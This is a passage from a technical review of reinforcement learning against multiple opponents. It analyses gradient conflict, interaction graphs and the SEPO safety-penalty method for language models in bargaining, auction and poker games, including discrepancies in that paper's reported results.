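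How much opponents conflict also depends on skill level. According to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), cycles are most common among mid-level players and fade near the top, where playing style decides fewer games. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. If learners pass through similar strategies as they improve, training signals from different opponents should conflict most in the middle of training.

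### Rock-paper-scissors in full

In a non-transitive game, improving against one opponent can mean getting worse against another. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to calculate this exactly. Suppose the learner has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each move, and a softmax function turns the three logits z into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

The gradient for each logit is its move's probability times that move's advantage. When all three logits are equal, every move has probability 1/3 and the learner's expected payoff against any opponent is 0, so the gradient for each logit is a third of its move's payoff.

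| Opponent always plays | Rock logit | Paper logit | Scissors logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Paper | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

The inner product of the rock and paper rows is −1/9, and each row has squared length 2/9, so the cosine is −1/2. The other two pairs have the same cosine. The three rows sum to zero.

After a step of size 0.3 along the rock row, the learner plays rock with probability 33.2%, paper with 36.7% and scissors with 30.1%. Its expected payoff rises by 0.067 against rock but falls by 0.032 against paper and 0.035 against scissors. The gain equals the total loss because any policy's payoffs against the three pure moves sum to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic when wins against some agents always come with equal losses against others.

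Now suppose the pool is half rock and half paper. The average gradient is (−1/6, 1/6, 0), which shifts probability from rock to paper. If training continues, the learner ends up always playing paper, which averages 0.5 points a game against the pool but loses every game to scissors.

The two opponents in this pool have conflicting gradients, but the learner can initially improve against both. Playing more paper helps against rock, and playing less rock helps against paper. The learner gets worse only against scissors, which is missing from the pool. A negative cosine between two opponents' gradients means that following one gradient alone hurts the learner against the other opponent, but a compromise between them may still help against both.

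*Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) uses MGDA, a method that can check for such a compromise. It rescales every gradient to length 1 and finds the weighted average with the smallest length. If that length is above zero, the average is a direction that improves every objective. The smallest length is 1/2 for rock and paper but zero when all three opponents are included, so no small change to the uniform policy helps against all of them.

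### What a cancelled gradient means

When gradients from different opponents cancel, the learner stops changing. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy has a zero gradient against a pool of opponents that together play each move equally often. A learner with a uniform policy should stop, since it is already at equilibrium. But a learner that plays rock 80% of the time and the other moves 10% each also gets no signal to change, although an opponent that always plays paper would win an average of 0.7 points a game from it.

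Balduzzi and colleagues point out that PSRO with the equilibrium rule can stall in a similar way. Once the pool's mixture is an equilibrium of the full game, training can't find a policy that does better against it than those already in the pool, even when there are strategies left to learn.

A learner can also stall because its policy puts too much probability on one action to change quickly. Suppose it plays paper 98% of the time and rock and scissors 1% each, and every opponent then switches to scissors. Rock would win every game, but the learner almost never plays it. Its gradient is about one-thirteenth as long as a uniform policy's would be against the same opponent.

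The lengths of the separate gradients help distinguish these cases. Long gradients that cancel mean the opponents push the policy in different directions. If all the gradients are short, the policy may have almost stopped exploring, the opponents may be far too weak or strong, or the policy may already be a best response to each of them.

Two further tests are more decisive. First, train a fresh learner against the same pool. If it gets more reward than the original, the original has stalled. Second, train an exploiter against the original. If the exploiter wins, the original is not at equilibrium, even if no policy could do better against its pool. The learner that plays 80% rock passes the first test but fails the second, so it needs a different pool rather than a better optimiser.

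### Strategic trade-offs and parameter interference

Conflicting updates can come from the game or from how the learner represents its policy. In a strategic trade-off, no policy that uses the available information does best against both opponents. In parameter interference, such a policy exists, but the updates conflict because the learner uses the same weights to respond to both opponents.

One round of rock-paper-scissors against an unknown opponent is a strategic trade-off. Paper is best against rock and scissors is best against paper, but the learner has to move before it learns anything about its opponent. The trade-off would disappear if the learner could see which opponent it was facing, but a bigger network would not help.

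Repeated play falls between these extremes, because the opponent's moves reveal its identity. In the eight-round prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a pool might contain one player that always defects and one that plays tit-for-tat. A learner can score at most 8 points against the defector and 26 against tit-for-tat, which it reaches by cooperating for seven rounds and defecting in the last. Whichever move the learner opens with, the opponent's first move identifies it, since tit-for-tat starts by cooperating. If the learner then plays its best reply, it scores 7 and 26 after opening with cooperation, or 8 and 25 after opening with defection. Each opening therefore falls only one point short of the maximum, against one of the two opponents.

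Opponents that learn complicate this further. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) drew opponents from a pool of players that favoured rock, paper or scissors. The learner didn't know which type it faced, but it could see the previous round's moves. Both sides updated their policies after each batch of games. Agents trained with three existing methods started by beating the opponent's favourite move, and the opponent soon moved towards an even mixture. An agent trained with the researchers' own method, which accounts for how its play will affect the opponent's learning, lost slightly in the first two batches and won much more in later ones. Even against the same pool, the best policy depends on what the learner can observe and how long it plays each opponent.

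Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, give a minimal example of parameter interference. An agent sees one of two contexts and chooses one of two actions. Action 1 earns a point in context 1, and action 2 earns a point in context 2. The contexts could be two opponents that the learner can recognise. The policy has a separate weight for each context and one shared bias, which makes action 1 more likely in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of the correct action in each context. The gradients are

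$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0, 1, -1).$$

Their cosine is −1/2 for every setting of the parameters, as in rock-paper-scissors with a uniform policy. But here a policy can be almost perfect in both contexts by relying on the separate weights, so the cosine alone is not enough to distinguish a trade-off from interference.

Interference can still slow learning severely. If the agent is right 50% of the time in context 1 and 10% of the time in context 2, following the combined gradient raises its accuracy in context 1 and lowers it in context 2. The agent has to master context 1 before it improves in context 2, and by then it rarely tries the action it needs there. In simulations that started from poor performance, about 20% of runs had a period when the rate of progress fell to 0.00001 or less. Using separate networks or removing the shared bias eliminated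 the interference.

Schaul and colleagues also trained the same policy by showing it the correct action in each context. The cosine was still −1/2, but the long plateaus disappeared. Policy-gradient learners are more vulnerable because they generate their own training data, and a policy that almost never picks the right action collects few rewarded examples of it. The researchers list training against multiple opponents among the settings where this is likely to happen, but they tested only the simplified problem.

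*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides a direct measurement in larger networks, using cooperative training in a game that rewards agents for choosing different actions. Each agent sees what everyone did in the previous step. The agents had either separate networks or one shared network, with or without a label identifying the agent it was acting for. The table shows their average rewards over ten random seeds.

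| Policy network | 2 agents | 4 agents | 16 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Shared, with agent label | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Shared, without label | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Without labels, the shared network lacks the information to assign different roles to agents that see the same thing. Adding labels makes a good shared policy possible, but training didn't find it. When the researchers removed the observations and kept only the labels, rewards rose, and the cosine between different agents' gradients went from negative to about zero. The game had not changed, so the conflict must have come from how the network combined its inputs. Sharing helped in a game that rewards identical actions, where 16 agents with one shared network and no labels scored 1.00, against 0.07 with separate networks.

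These were teammates, but the same logic applies to opponents. Training a separate network against each opponent doesn't show whether a conflict is interference or a strategic trade-off, because it removes the shared weights and also tells each network which opponent it will face. A better test is to compare the two specialists in situations where the learner's observations so far could have come from play against either opponent. If every such situation has a move that is best against both opponents, one policy could match both specialists, and any conflict is interference. Otherwise, there is a strategic trade-off. Telling the learner which opponent it is playing can remove this trade-off, but projecting one gradient away from another does not.

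### Measuring conflict between opponents

Conflict between opponents can be measured by freezing the learner, playing many games against each opponent, computing one gradient per opponent and taking the cosine between each pair of gradients. However, gradient estimates are noisy. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) computed ten gradient estimates from the same policy on simulated robot-control tasks, using fresh data each time. With about 2,000 state-action pairs per estimate, a typical amount in training, the estimates were only weakly aligned, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. Alignment got worse on harder tasks and later in training. A low cosine between two opponents' gradients is therefore weak evidence of conflict on its own, since two batches of games against the same opponent might also produce one.

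Even in rock-paper-scissors, gradients from single games can agree when the true gradients conflict. Suppose a learner that chooses moves uniformly at random plays one game against rock and one against paper. If it beats rock with paper and loses to paper with rock, the gradients from those two games have a cosine of +1/2, although the true value is −1/2. This happens in a quarter of the cases where neither game is a tie.

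The remedy is to split the games against each opponent into two random halves and compute a gradient from each half. The cosine between halves from the same opponent shows how much agreement the noise allows. The researcher then compares it with the cosine between halves from different opponents. The split should be between whole games, because moves within a game are not independent. If the noise in different halves is independent, the true cosine is approximately

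$$\cos(g_A, g_B) \approx \frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_{AA}\, c_{BB}}},$$

where c_AB is the measured cosine between opponents, and c_AA and c_BB are the measured cosines between two halves from the same opponent. If c_AA and c_BB are both 0.10, a measured c_AB of −0.05 points to a true cosine of about −0.5, while a measured value of 0.10 means the two opponents push in the same direction. If c_AA or c_BB is close to zero, the correction becomes unreliable and the only solution is to play more games.

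*CORD* (2026), a paper on language models, shows why this control matters. It compares the gradient of a reinforcement-learning reward with that of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a teacher. In a shopping task with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the two gradients was negative in 1,322 of 2,741 mini-batches, or 48.2%. Unrelated directions would also have a negative cosine about half the time, so this rate alone is not evidence of frequent conflict.

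*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) makes a comparison much like the same-opponent split. It measures the angle between gradients from a model's reasoning and gradients from its tool use, against the angle between gradients of the same type from different attempts. Gradients of the same type were closely aligned, while those of different types were nearly perpendicular, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. However, perpendicular gradients do not conflict under the definition used here.

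A single cosine for a whole network can also hide conflict in one part of it. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the cosine between mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero throughout training, yet the model later got worse at mathematics. Computing cosines for separate layers may reveal more, and compressing the gradients first can reduce the computing resources this requires. *ASTOR* (2026) compresses each task's gradient by summing along all but the last dimension of each block of weights. In 480 comparisons on a 7-billion-parameter model, the compressed gradients gave nearly the same similarities as the full gradients.

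Different opponents also lead the learner into different situations. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found that, in models that predict molecular properties, gradient cosines stopped tracking the relationships between tasks when the tasks shared fewer than 30% of their molecules. The threshold may differ for games, but the problem is similar. If one opponent always attacks early and another never does, a low cosine may only mean that the learner practised different skills. Comparing gradients from the opening, before the games diverge, would reduce this effect.

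Even an accurate cosine between two gradients is a limited guide to results. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted pairs of conflicting gradients during multi-task training and found that the count did not correlate well with final performance. A negative cosine describes the effect of one very small step, and later steps may undo the harm. A more direct test is to train a copy of the learner against opponent A for a while and then measure its results against B.

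### Interaction graphs

If the gradients from different opponents cancel out, one response is to train each learner against fewer opponents. Garnelo and colleagues tested this with interaction graphs, which specify who trains against whom in a group of agents learning simultaneously. An arrow from one agent to another means that the first updates its policy using their games, though the second may not. The arrow's weight sets how often they play. Zhang and colleagues use a similar table of probabilities to describe many self-play algorithms in a common form.

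The experiments compared nine graphs:

| Graph | Each agent trains against |
| --- | --- |
| All-to-all | Every agent, including itself |
| Self-play | A past version of itself |
| Cycle | The next agent in a ring |
| Hierarchical cycle | The next agent in a ring, except for one agent outside the ring that trains against everyone in it |
| PSRO | Every agent with a lower number |
| Play better | Agents it is losing to |
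| Play worse | Agents it is beating |
| Play worse and self | Agents it is beating, and itself |
| Rectified Nash | Agents it is beating, if it is part of the group's equilibrium mixture; otherwise itself |

Rectified Nash came from the earlier work by Balduzzi and colleagues, who argued that training agents against opponents that beat them makes the group less varied. For example, a rock player that trains against paper becomes more like scissors, and so on around the cycle. In two resource-allocation games, groups whose agents trained against opponents they already beat outperformed groups that used self-play or trained against the whole equilibrium mixture.

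Garnelo and colleagues began with two kinds of simple game. The first was a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, with either three or seven basic strategies, in which each strategy is a point on a plane and a stronger rock beats a weaker one. The second was Colonel Blotto, where two players each divide 100 tokens among seven areas and try to win the most areas. They trained 15 groups of four agents on each graph and kept the ten most diverse groups for the main comparison. Their diversity measure counts the ways agents beat each other, but gives weight only to agents in the equilibrium mixture, so a group with one dominant agent scores zero.

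Directed cycles did well in these games. Agents that all trained against each other had the same objective and tended to chase the same strategy around the plane. In a directed cycle, each agent had a different target and could specialise, so the group usually covered rock, paper and scissors. More diverse groups also tended to perform better. The hierarchical cycle suited the rock-paper-scissors games but was less effective in Blotto, whose strategies don't form a simple ring. Graphs that adapted during training worked better in both.

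The StarCraft II experiment tested five of the nine graphs. Each group again had four agents, which started from a policy that imitated human play and trained for 3 billion steps. To keep the game manageable, the experiment used one race and one map, with no snapshots or exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league. Performance is the average win rate of a group's best agent against test agents with various hard-coded strategies. Coverage is the share of the race's 19 unit types that the group regularly built, and diversity measures how much the agents differed in the units they built.

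| Graph | Performance | Coverage | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-to-all | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| Hierarchical cycle | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| Self-play | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| Rectified Nash | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| Cycle | 30% | 74% | 12% |

The cycle came last by a wide margin, so the result from the simple games did not hold here. Training against everyone, which should have produced the most cancellation, gave the highest score and the most diverse group. The cycle group was more diverse than the self-play group but much weaker, so diversity alone didn't guarantee strength. The rectified Nash group collapsed onto a single dominant agent and didn't recover. The researchers report no error bars, so the differences among the top four graphs could easily be chance, but the cycle's deficit of at least 13 points is less likely to be.

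The experiment did not establish why the cycle failed. One possible explanation is that a StarCraft II player, unlike a player in a single round of rock-paper-scissors, can scout an opponent's base and change plans, so many apparent trade-offs disappear once the learner knows what it is facing. StarCraft II also demands a lot of general skill, which an agent in a ring has to learn from just one opponent. Later projects have used interaction graphs in other settings. *Diversifying AI* (2023) used one for a league of chess agents, and *NeuPL* (2022) used one for a population represented by a single network. For a complex game, the StarCraft II results favour starting with a broad pool and removing opponents only if measurements show that they interfere with learning.

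## When one opponent is scored by two objectives

The opponents described so far are used only to measure how much the learner can earn. Some training methods also use opponents to measure things the learner should avoid, such as being exploited. An objective-specific pool is a set of opponents used to compute only one term of the reward. If an opponent belongs to two of these pools, the learner's play against it is scored twice, and the two scores may conflict.

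Arumugam and colleagues forbid such overlaps in safe equilibrium policy optimization (SEPO), their method for training language models on strategic games. They call an overlap an implementation bug that "nullifies the safety gradient". A short derivation shows that an overlap nullifies the gradient only in a special case. Usually the learner faces a weighted trade-off between the two objectives, and in a zero-sum game the objectives agree.

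### SEPO's reward and its pools

SEPO subtracts three penalties from the learner's payoff:

$$J(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda_e\, e(\pi) - \lambda_c\, c(\pi) - \lambda_x\, x(\pi).$$

Here u is the learner's average payoff, e is how much adversarial opponents gain from playing against it, c is how often it joins a partner in harmful coordination, and x is the harm to others or to both players together. Three pools of scripted bots supply the estimates of u, e and c, but x has no pool of its own. In an auction, x reflects inefficient allocation of the item, and in bargaining it is the rate at which talks break down.

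The exploitation weight λ_e is 3 in bargaining, 2.4 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1.5 in Kuhn poker and 1.2 in the auction. The weight on x, λ_x, is 1.8 in every game except Kuhn poker, where λ_c and λ_x are both zero because players in a two-player zero-sum game can't gain by colluding.

For exploitation, the formula is

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{o \in E}\big[V(\pi, o) - f\big],$$

where E is the exploitation pool, V is the opponent's payoff and f is a fair payoff, such as 3 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma or an even split in bargaining. However, when Arumugam and colleagues describe their experiments, they define the measure as the extra payoff that adversaries earn over the learner. That is V − U, where U is the learner's own payoff.

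The published numbers fit the second definition, V − U, better. One model's exploitation score in the prisoner's dilemma is 5.000 points a round. An opponent can earn at most 5 a round, so V − f is at most 2, but V − U can reach 5. Another score, 0.625, is exactly the average lead per round that a permanent defector has over tit-for-tat after eight rounds, because the defector gains a 5-point lead in the first round and adds nothing to it afterwards.

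Arumugam and colleagues average each adversary's results separately before averaging across adversaries, so that good results against one cannot hide weakness against another. Suppose the learner plays 90 games against an adversary that averages 1 point below a fair payoff, and 10 against one that averages 4 points above it. The average over all 100 games is −0.5, which looks safe, but the average of the two adversaries' averages is 1.5 points above the fair payoff.

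This helps only when opponents play different numbers of games. With equal numbers, the two calculations give the same answer, and a win over one opponent can still offset a loss to another in the average. Setting each negative gain to zero before averaging would prevent that. The formula doesn't include this step, but the code may, since no negative exploitation scores appear in the results.

Exploitability, as usually defined, depends only on the worst-case opponent, so it has no averaging problem. SEPO's exploitation pools contain one or two adversaries each, and Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that they measure an advantage within the pool rather than the worst case.

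### What a shared opponent does to the gradient

Suppose one opponent is in both the payoff pool and the exploitation pool. Let w be its weight in the payoff term and L its weight in the exploitation penalty, including λ_e. The part of the objective that involves this opponent is wU − L(V − f). The fair payoff f is a constant, so the gradient is

$$w\,\nabla U - L\,\nabla V.$$

This assumes that the penalty reaches the gradient at all, which depends on how the training code computes advantages.

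In a zero-sum game, V = −U, and the gradient becomes (w + L)∇U. Earning more from the opponent and conceding less to it are the same thing, so scoring the opponent by both objectives only gives it more weight.

In a common-payoff game, V = U, and the gradient is (w − L)∇U. The two terms point in opposite directions and cancel only if w = L. If w is larger, the learner still improves the shared payoff, but more slowly. If L is larger, training lowers the shared payoff, because the penalty for helping the partner outweighs the learner's own reward. The safety term then overrides the payoff term, which is the opposite of what the SEPO paper warns about.

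Most of SEPO's games are general-sum. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that every two-player game splits uniquely into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) writes the two parts as

$$C = \frac{U+V}{2}, \qquad D = \frac{U-V}{2}.$$

C is what the players share, and D is what one gains at the other's expense. Since U = C + D and V = C − D, the objective for a shared opponent is

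$$wU - LV = (w-L)\,C + (w+L)\,D,$$

leaving out the constant. The overlap therefore increases the weight on competition and reduces the weight on shared gains. At w = L, the shared part disappears and the learner simply maximises its lead over the opponent. That is still a strong training signal, unless the game has no competitive part.

*The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) describes such attitudes as an angle. Its cosine is the weight on a player's own result, and its sine is the weight on the other player's. A selfish player is at 0° and a purely competitive one at −90°. If an overlap has w = L, the learner is at −45°, and if L is three times w, it is at about −72°. According to *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a game becomes zero-sum when all the agents give each other's payoffs a weight of −1.

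If the penalty is the opponent's lead, V − U, the result changes, because the learner's own payoff now appears in both terms. The gradients under the two definitions are:

| Type of game | Penalty on the opponent's gain, V − f | Penalty on the opponent's lead, V − U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-sum | (w + L)∇U | (w + 2L)∇U |
| Common-payoff | (w − L)∇U | w∇U |
| General-sum | (w − L)∇C + (w + L)∇D | w∇C + (w + 2L)∇D |

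When the penalty is the lead, the shared part keeps its full weight w. In a common-payoff game, neither player can take a lead, so the penalty has no gradient and the payoff gradient is unaffected, whichever pools the opponent belongs to.

When the gain is the penalty, an action's combined advantage is w times its advantage for the learner minus L times its advantage for the opponent. The two terms therefore conflict when the action is better than average for both players or worse than average for both, and reinforce each other when it is better than average for one and worse for the other.

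In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, both terms favour defection, because it raises the learner's payoff and lowers the opponent's whatever the opponent does. Over eight rounds against tit-for-tat, the terms conflict. Always cooperating earns each player 24 points, while always defecting earns the learner 12 and its opponent 7. The payoff term therefore favours cooperation by 12 points, and the penalty favours defection by 17. If those are the only options, the learner should cooperate when L is below about 0.71w and defect when L is higher.

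### A bot that demands 8 out of 10

SEPO's simpler bargaining game includes a scripted bot that is in both pools. In each of four rounds, two players divide a pie of 10 by naming their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than 10, each player receives its demand. Otherwise, both get nothing. The bot always demands 8, so a learner can get at most 2 from it per round.

Accepting 2 gives the learner a higher payoff than breakdown, but it also incurs a penalty because the deal gives the bot 3 points more than its fair share of 5. With w = 1 and L = 3, accepting scores 2 − 3 × 3 = −7. Breakdown scores 0 − 3 × (−5) = +15, because the formula rewards the learner for pushing the bot below its fair share. If the code sets negative penalties to zero, breakdown scores 0, which is still higher than −7.

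The preference changes at a much lower weight. With w = 1, accepting scores 2 − 3L and breakdown scores 5L, so the two are equal at L = 0.25. They are equal at L = 2/3 if negative penalties are set to zero, and at L = 1/3 if the penalty is the bot's lead of 6 points.

Breakdown also has a cost of its own, because SEPO's third penalty subtracts 1.8 times the breakdown rate. This raises the weight at which the learner should start refusing:

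| Exploitation penalty | Flip point for L without the breakdown penalty | Flip point for L with the breakdown penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain over the fair share | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Gain over the fair share, never below zero | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| Lead over the learner | 0.33 | 0.63 |

All these figures are well below 3. They use the game's raw payoffs, whereas SEPO rescales payoffs before subtracting the penalties, which makes the breakdown penalty relatively heavier. Even if the whole pie were worth only 3 points after rescaling, breakdown would still be the better choice at L = 3.

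The bot is one of four in the payoff pool and one of two in the exploitation pool, but these calculations also assume equal shares. Its penalty therefore counts twice as much relative to its payoff as they assume. Without the breakdown penalty, the values of λ_e at which the preference flips fall by half, to about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.17. Changing the size of an objective-specific pool changes the trade-off, even if every λ stays the same.

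Refusing the bot's offer earns nothing, since the bot never lowers its demand, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. A human or a learning agent might make a better offer after a refusal. By choosing a weight of 3, the designer has decided that the learner should give up a small profit to avoid an unfair deal. Scoring the same bot by both objectives lets that decision override the payoff term.

### Weighing two goals on the same games

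For years, poker researchers have trained against one opponent for two purposes. In a restricted Nash response, the learner tries to exploit a model of its opponent while staying safe in case the model is wrong. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as two copies of a game that the learner cannot tell apart. The learner faces a fixed strategy taken from the model with probability p, and an opponent free to play its best with probability 1 − p. It plays an equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1.

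The two aims conflict, but a range of compromises is possible. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) found that p = 0.5 captured 46% of the available gain from one flawed opponent, with only 6% of the exploitability of a full best response. Other opponents gave quite different trade-offs, which suggests that a single λ_e may suit some members of a pool badly.

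Balancing both aims in a single strategy also mattered. Li and Huang's method, which does this, had an exploitability of 0.15. When they switched between a safe strategy and a full best response from game to game, using the same opponent model and mixing weight, the exploitability was 2.04.

Language-model training often scores one response for two purposes. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, scored every response from a 4-billion-parameter model separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they added the two gradients, they recorded no conflicts during training. A standard method that merges the two rewards raised harmlessness on one safety test set from 6.40 to 6.94. Versions of their method that learned more had some conflicts late in training.

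These are single responses to prompts, without opponents, and helpfulness may be easier to combine with harmlessness than profit is with fairness. Still, scoring the responses on both objectives did not erase the safety signal. When reward and safety gradients conflict, researchers usually try to balance them. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, looks for an update that serves both.

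### Overlaps in the published pools

Arumugam and colleagues list pools that overlap in three of the five games, although they describe the pools as disjoint. Bold type marks the bots that appear twice.

| Game | Payoff pool | Exploitation pool | Collusion pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, mixed, grim trigger | Always defect, alternating defect | Always cooperate |
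| Auction | Truthful, conservative, shaded, adaptive | Aggressive | Collusive low bidder |
| Single-issue bargaining | **Demand 5**, demand 6, concede, **demand 8** | Demand 7, **demand 8** | **Demand 5** |
| Multi-issue bargaining | **Fair split**, tit-for-tat, concede | Greedy, hardball | **Fair split** |
| Kuhn poker | **Near-Nash**, tight, loose | **Near-Nash**, always bet | None |

These overlaps should have different effects. The demand-8 bot creates the trade-off already worked out. The near-Nash bot in Kuhn poker creates no conflict, because the game is zero-sum, but the learner gets less from it than from a weaker bot. Against an exact equilibrium opponent, every action in an equilibrium strategy has the same expected payoff, so the learner finds out that folding a king is bad but not how often to bluff with a jack.

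The fair-split bots are harder to judge because Arumugam and colleagues don't say exactly what counts as collusion in bargaining. If the penalty applies to greedy demands, it discourages the same behavior as the payoff term, since demanding more than 5 from a bot that demands 5 ends in breakdown. If it applies to agreements, it penalizes the same fair deal that the payoff term encourages.

Making the pools disjoint wouldn't remove every conflict. Suppose the demand-8 bot stayed in the payoff pool but left the exploitation pool. Players name their demands at the same time, so in the first round the learner doesn't know which bot it faces. To earn anything from the demand-8 bot in that round, the learner must demand 2 or less. That demand also produces a deal with the demand-7 bot, which is still in the exploitation pool and would get more than its fair share. The conflict ends only after the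 first round, when the learner has seen its opponent's demand.

No published experiment compares overlapping SEPO pools with disjoint ones. The results across games don't suggest that overlap is decisive. At the checkpoints chosen for the paper's summary, SEPO made models harder to exploit than the original model in half of the combinations of model and game, both with overlapping pools (three of six) and without them (two of four). But the games differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

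A proper test would be to train several copies with the demand-8 bot in both pools and several with it in only one, keeping its weight in that pool the same for both groups. Logging the payoff and penalty gradients separately for that bot would show whether they cancel.

### Results in bargaining and poker

Arumugam and colleagues first trained two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, to imitate scripted strategies, then trained them with SEPO for up to 100 steps. The table shows exploitation scores, where lower is better, and safety scores, where higher is better. The safety score is SEPO's objective, except that they halved the collusion weight in bargaining for evaluation.

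| Game and model | Exploitation: original → imitation → SEPO | Safety: original → imitation → SEPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-issue bargaining, Gemma (step 25) | 0.00 → 3.00 → 2.00 | −1.32 → −3.34 → −2.01 |
| Single-issue bargaining, Qwen (final) | 1.50 → 2.00 → 0.00 | −4.98 → −3.20 → −0.74 |
| Multi-issue bargaining, Gemma (step 75) | 0.06 → 6.03 → 0.14 | −0.32 → −2.77 → +2.19 |
| Multi-issue bargaining, Qwen (final) | 0.78 → 1.72 → 2.86 | −1.28 → −2.23 → −2.56 |
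| Kuhn poker, Gemma (final) | 0.21 → 0.00 → 0.00 | −1.40 → −0.93 → −0.38 |
| Kuhn poker, Qwen (step 75) | 0.71 → 0.35 → 0.00 | −3.69 → −3.14 → −1.71 |
| Kuhn poker, Qwen (final) | 0.71 → 0.35 → 0.85 | −3.69 → −3.14 → −4.60 |

The main results cover Gemma in multi-issue bargaining and Qwen in single-issue bargaining, the game in which each model did better. An appendix reports the other two pairings, and in both the trained model was easier to exploit than the original. Qwen's exploitation score in the multi-issue game rose from 0.78 to 2.86. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's long answers, which often contained more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning with the offer in the middle, where the software had trouble finding it. Allowing longer answers and using a more flexible stopping rule did not solve the problem.

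They explain Gemma's regression in the single-issue game differently, saying that the original model already demanded whatever its opponent left over, so SEPO had nothing to improve. But a player with that policy would learn to accept 2 from the bot that demands 8, giving the bot well over a fair share. An exploitation score of zero instead fits a model that usually refuses such offers.

The same applies to Qwen's exploitation score of zero after SEPO. The two adversaries demand 7 and 8, so they get more than the learner in any deal. If exploitation measures how much more the adversary gets than the learner, the score can be zero only if Qwen makes no deals with either of them. A penalty weight of 3 should produce this behaviour, even though one of the two bots is also in the payoff pool. Qwen's average payoff against that pool still doubled, from 1.08 to 2.17.

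The paper's most prominent result is Gemma's in multi-issue bargaining, where its payoff rose by 81%, from 6.04 to 10.93, and its safety score became positive. The exploitation and breakdown penalties contributed little to the improvement in that score, since exploitation was slightly higher than in the original model and breakdown fell only from 0.70 to 0.60. Nearly all the gain must have come from the higher payoff or from less collusion, which the paper doesn't report separately. SEPO did reverse the damage done by imitation, which had raised the exploitation score to 6.03.

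In Kuhn poker, Gemma's exploitation score reached zero after imitation alone. SEPO then kept it at zero while raising the payoff from 0 to 0.249 per hand. Qwen's score reached zero at step 75 but finished at 0.847, worse than before training. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the rise to drift away from the reference model and advise checking exploitation throughout training instead of using the last checkpoint.

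Qwen was probably still not close to equilibrium at step 75, because it lost 0.267 per hand to the payoff pool. In equilibrium, the player who acts first loses only 1/18 of a chip per hand (about 0.06), and the other player wins the same amount. So some bots in the payoff pool were beating Qwen while its exploitation score was zero. The tight and loose bots are the most likely ones, because neither is in the exploitation pool.

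These comparisons also omit reinforcement learning with payoff alone, although Arumugam and colleagues state that SEPO improves on it. Further training on payoff might have produced some of the same gains. In Kuhn poker it could plausibly have produced most of them, because earning more against a bot is the same as losing less to it.

### Where the text and tables disagree

For Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, the paper contains two incompatible sets of results:

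| Stage | Exploitation in the text | Exploitation in the table | Safety in the text | Safety in the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.625 | 0.703 | −0.297 | +0.761 |
| Imitation | 0.625 | 0.828 | −0.048 | +0.455 |
| SEPO | 0.625 | 0.703 | Negative | +0.772 |

According to the text, imitation improved safety, but the table shows a decline. An appendix repeats the 0.625 figure for all three stages, so the discrepancy is more than a single misprint. The entries in the main table are at least consistent with SEPO's formula. For the original model, subtracting 2.4 × 0.703 for exploitation and 1.8 × 0.155 for the cost to others from the payoff of 2.741 gives 0.775, close to the reported 0.761. The collusion penalty could account for the small difference. In both versions, SEPO left Gemma about as exploitable as it started.

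Qwen's numbers are the same in the text and the table. Its exploitation score fell from 5.000 to 3.125 after imitation, then to 1.250 after SEPO. This is one of the clearest improvements in the paper, and it occurred in a game where the pools do not overlap.

Some of the Kuhn poker safety scores don't follow from the formula. After imitation, Gemma's payoff and exploitation score were both zero, and the other two penalties have zero weight in this game, so its safety score should also be zero. The reported value is −0.931. Until that is explained, the payoff and exploitation columns are a better guide to the Kuhn results than the safety column.

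Three broader statements by Arumugam and colleagues also conflict with their tables. They call Gemma's multi-issue result the only positive safety score in the study, but all three of Gemma's scores in the prisoner's dilemma table are positive. They also call it the only bargaining result in which a model earned more than its opponents relative to their combined payoff. Gemma scored +0.17 on that measure, but the untrained Qwen scored +0.12 in the same game. Finally, they write that imitation consistently made models easier to exploit. Across the ten combinations of model and game in their summary, imitation made models easier to exploit in five, harder in four and made no difference in one.

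## How baselines and normalisation create or erase a signal

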